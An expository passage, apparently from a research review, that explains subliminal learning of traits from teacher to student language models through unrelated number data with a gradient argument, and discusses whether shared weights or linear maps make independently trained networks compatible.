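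In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from text that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025). In one, they prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on those numbers. The student sometimes came to favour cats too, and made cat puns. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also appeared in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) later found it in Gemma-3-4B.

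The trait passes mainly when the teacher and the student start from the same weights. A single step of gradient descent shows why this might be. Suppose both start from weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes a small step $\Delta=-\epsilon\nabla L$ that lowers a loss $L$ measuring the trait. On an unrelated input, the teacher's outputs change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student trains to copy these outputs under squared error, its first step is

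$$\Delta_S=\eta J^\top J\Delta,$$

where $\eta$ is its learning rate. The student's own loss on the trait then changes by about

$$\nabla L\cdot\Delta_S=-\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\|J\Delta\|^2,$$

which is never positive. For small enough steps, copying the teacher on any data moves the student towards the trait, unless the trait left the teacher's outputs on that data unchanged.

For example, take a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its preference for cats is $a$, and its output on a number sequence is $a+b$. Raising $a$ by 0.1 in the teacher also raises the teacher's output on numbers by 0.1. When a student is trained to match this output, gradient descent raises both of its weights by 0.05, because they contribute equally. The student's preference for cats therefore rises by 0.05, although it was trained only on numbers.

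The argument fails for a student with unrelated starting weights, because its outputs may depend on its weights differently. If its output on numbers were $b-a$, copying a rise of 0.1 would lower $a$ by 0.05 and weaken the student's preference for cats.

The student model trains on text in the usual way, without paired activations or a learned map between the two models. Training changes the right weights because small weight changes affect both models similarly.

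The teacher's and student's coordinates don't have to match for the trait to pass between them. The student would acquire it just as easily if its hidden units were reordered before training, because ordinary gradient descent would make the same changes in the new order. So the trait should also pass between two independently pretrained models that differ only in the order of their units. When a trait doesn't pass between independently pretrained models, they must differ in some other way. This failure isn't evidence against a linear map between their activations, because such a map doesn't require the two models to respond alike to changes in their weights.

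The experiments also differ from the setting of the one-step argument. The argument assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through a small change in its weights, but the cat-loving teacher had only a prompt. It therefore applies only if the prompt affects the outputs roughly as a small weight change would. The student also takes many training steps and learns from sampled numbers instead of the teacher's full output probabilities.

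*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. If that is right, the gradient argument can't be the whole explanation, because it applies equally to ordinary fine-tuning.

### Models that share data instead of weights

Developers train language models on much of the same web text, sometimes reuse a tokenizer, and sometimes train one model on another's outputs. A linear map between two models with unrelated weights may therefore exist because both learned from the same material.

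Training on the same text doesn't give two networks common weights, so this possibility doesn't support the view that shared ancestry is necessary. It does limit how far one can generalise from existing models to models with truly separate histories.

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether adding a second language to the training data changes how a model represents English concepts. They trained 40 language models with 310 million parameters each, all with the same architecture, tokenizer and training recipe. They trained some only on English and the others on English plus one of eight other languages.

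They fitted a rotation between each pair of models on 3,000 common English words and compared the models on 1,000 other concepts. The comparison used 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. If $x_w^A$ is model A's activation for concept $w$, and $u^A$ is the unit vector pointing from one end of a contrast to the other in model A, the mismatch is the average over concepts of

$$\left|x_w^A\cdot u^A-x_w^B\cdot u^B\right|.$$

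English-only models that differed only in their random seed had an average mismatch of 2.26 after 1,500 training steps and 3.20 after 3,000. Adding a second language raised the mismatch by 0.39 on average, or about 14%, with the largest increase in the middle layers. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the language learned alongside English changes how a model represents English concepts, even after alignment. But most of the mismatch was already present between English-only models.

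The fitted rotation does not affect this measure, because it turns the concept and the contrast together and leaves their inner product unchanged. The added mismatch was therefore the same, 0.386, whether the researchers fitted the rotation on the middle-layer activations or only on the vectors that enter the first layer. This means the study compares the models' internal geometry, and no rotation could remove the differences it finds.

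A general affine map could remove some of them. The added mismatch with such a map was 0.58, higher than with a rotation. But Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the affine map only on the input vectors and then applied it to activations in later layers, where there is no particular reason to expect it to work. The result doesn't show that an affine map would fail if it were fitted at the layer where it is applied.

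They also don't state whether a bilingual model started from the same random weights as its English-only partner. If it did, those pairs had an advantage over the English-only pairs with different seeds, and the 14% would understate the effect of the second language.

In another part of the study, training two models on the same documents didn't consistently make them more alike. When both models were trained on the same amount of English, the median added mismatch was 0.16 with the same English documents and 0.18 with different ones. When total training was equal, it was 0.53 with shared documents and 0.32 with different ones. However, all the English came from one collection of child-oriented text, so even the different documents were similar in kind.

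A shared tokenizer doesn't seem necessary for compatibility, at least between text encoders, because Dar's nearly rigid maps connect encoders whose backbones split text differently. Training on another model's outputs is harder to rule out as a factor. Distillation experiments by Nielsen and colleagues suggest that it could make unrelated models more compatible without giving them common coordinates.

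Image classifiers trained only on numbered classes avoid most of these problems, because they share no text or tokenizer with language models and aren't trained on their outputs. Murphy and Brostow's rotations still worked between the two kinds of model, but the rotated vectors had a far weaker effect than the image models' own. Much of the closer match between language models may therefore depend on similar data.

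### What a failure without a translator can prove

In the branching experiments and subliminal learning, related networks succeed where unrelated ones fail. But the networks are tested as they are, with no map between them. Unrelated networks should fail such a test whether or not a linear map would make them compatible, so their failure doesn't show whether compatibility up to a linear map requires shared ancestry.

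To show that shared ancestry is necessary, researchers would have to fit a suitable map between unrelated networks and find that it fails where related networks succeed. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks often fails at ordinary width when their units are only reordered first, which is some evidence that ancestry is necessary. But reordering is a very restricted kind of map, and adding a rotation was enough for the vision transformers that Theus and colleagues tested. Activations can be translated between unrelated image classifiers with an affine map, and between text encoders with a nearly rigid one, which is direct evidence that a map can replace shared ancestry.

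Fitting a map between independently trained networks can take anywhere from a few hundred anchors, for two pretrained encoders, to the hundreds of millions of tokens that Li and Shen used to align small language models for averaging. Copies of one network that branch late enough in training can be averaged without this alignment.

Whether shared ancestry is necessary is least settled for the middle layers of language models. Zhang and Xin replaced activations there with translated ones and the replacement failed, but they didn't try it between two branched copies. If an affine map worked between branched copies but failed between unrelated models, with the same layer, anchors and training objective, that would be evidence that ancestry provides something a linear translator can't. If both failed, the problem would more likely be the method of replacing activations.
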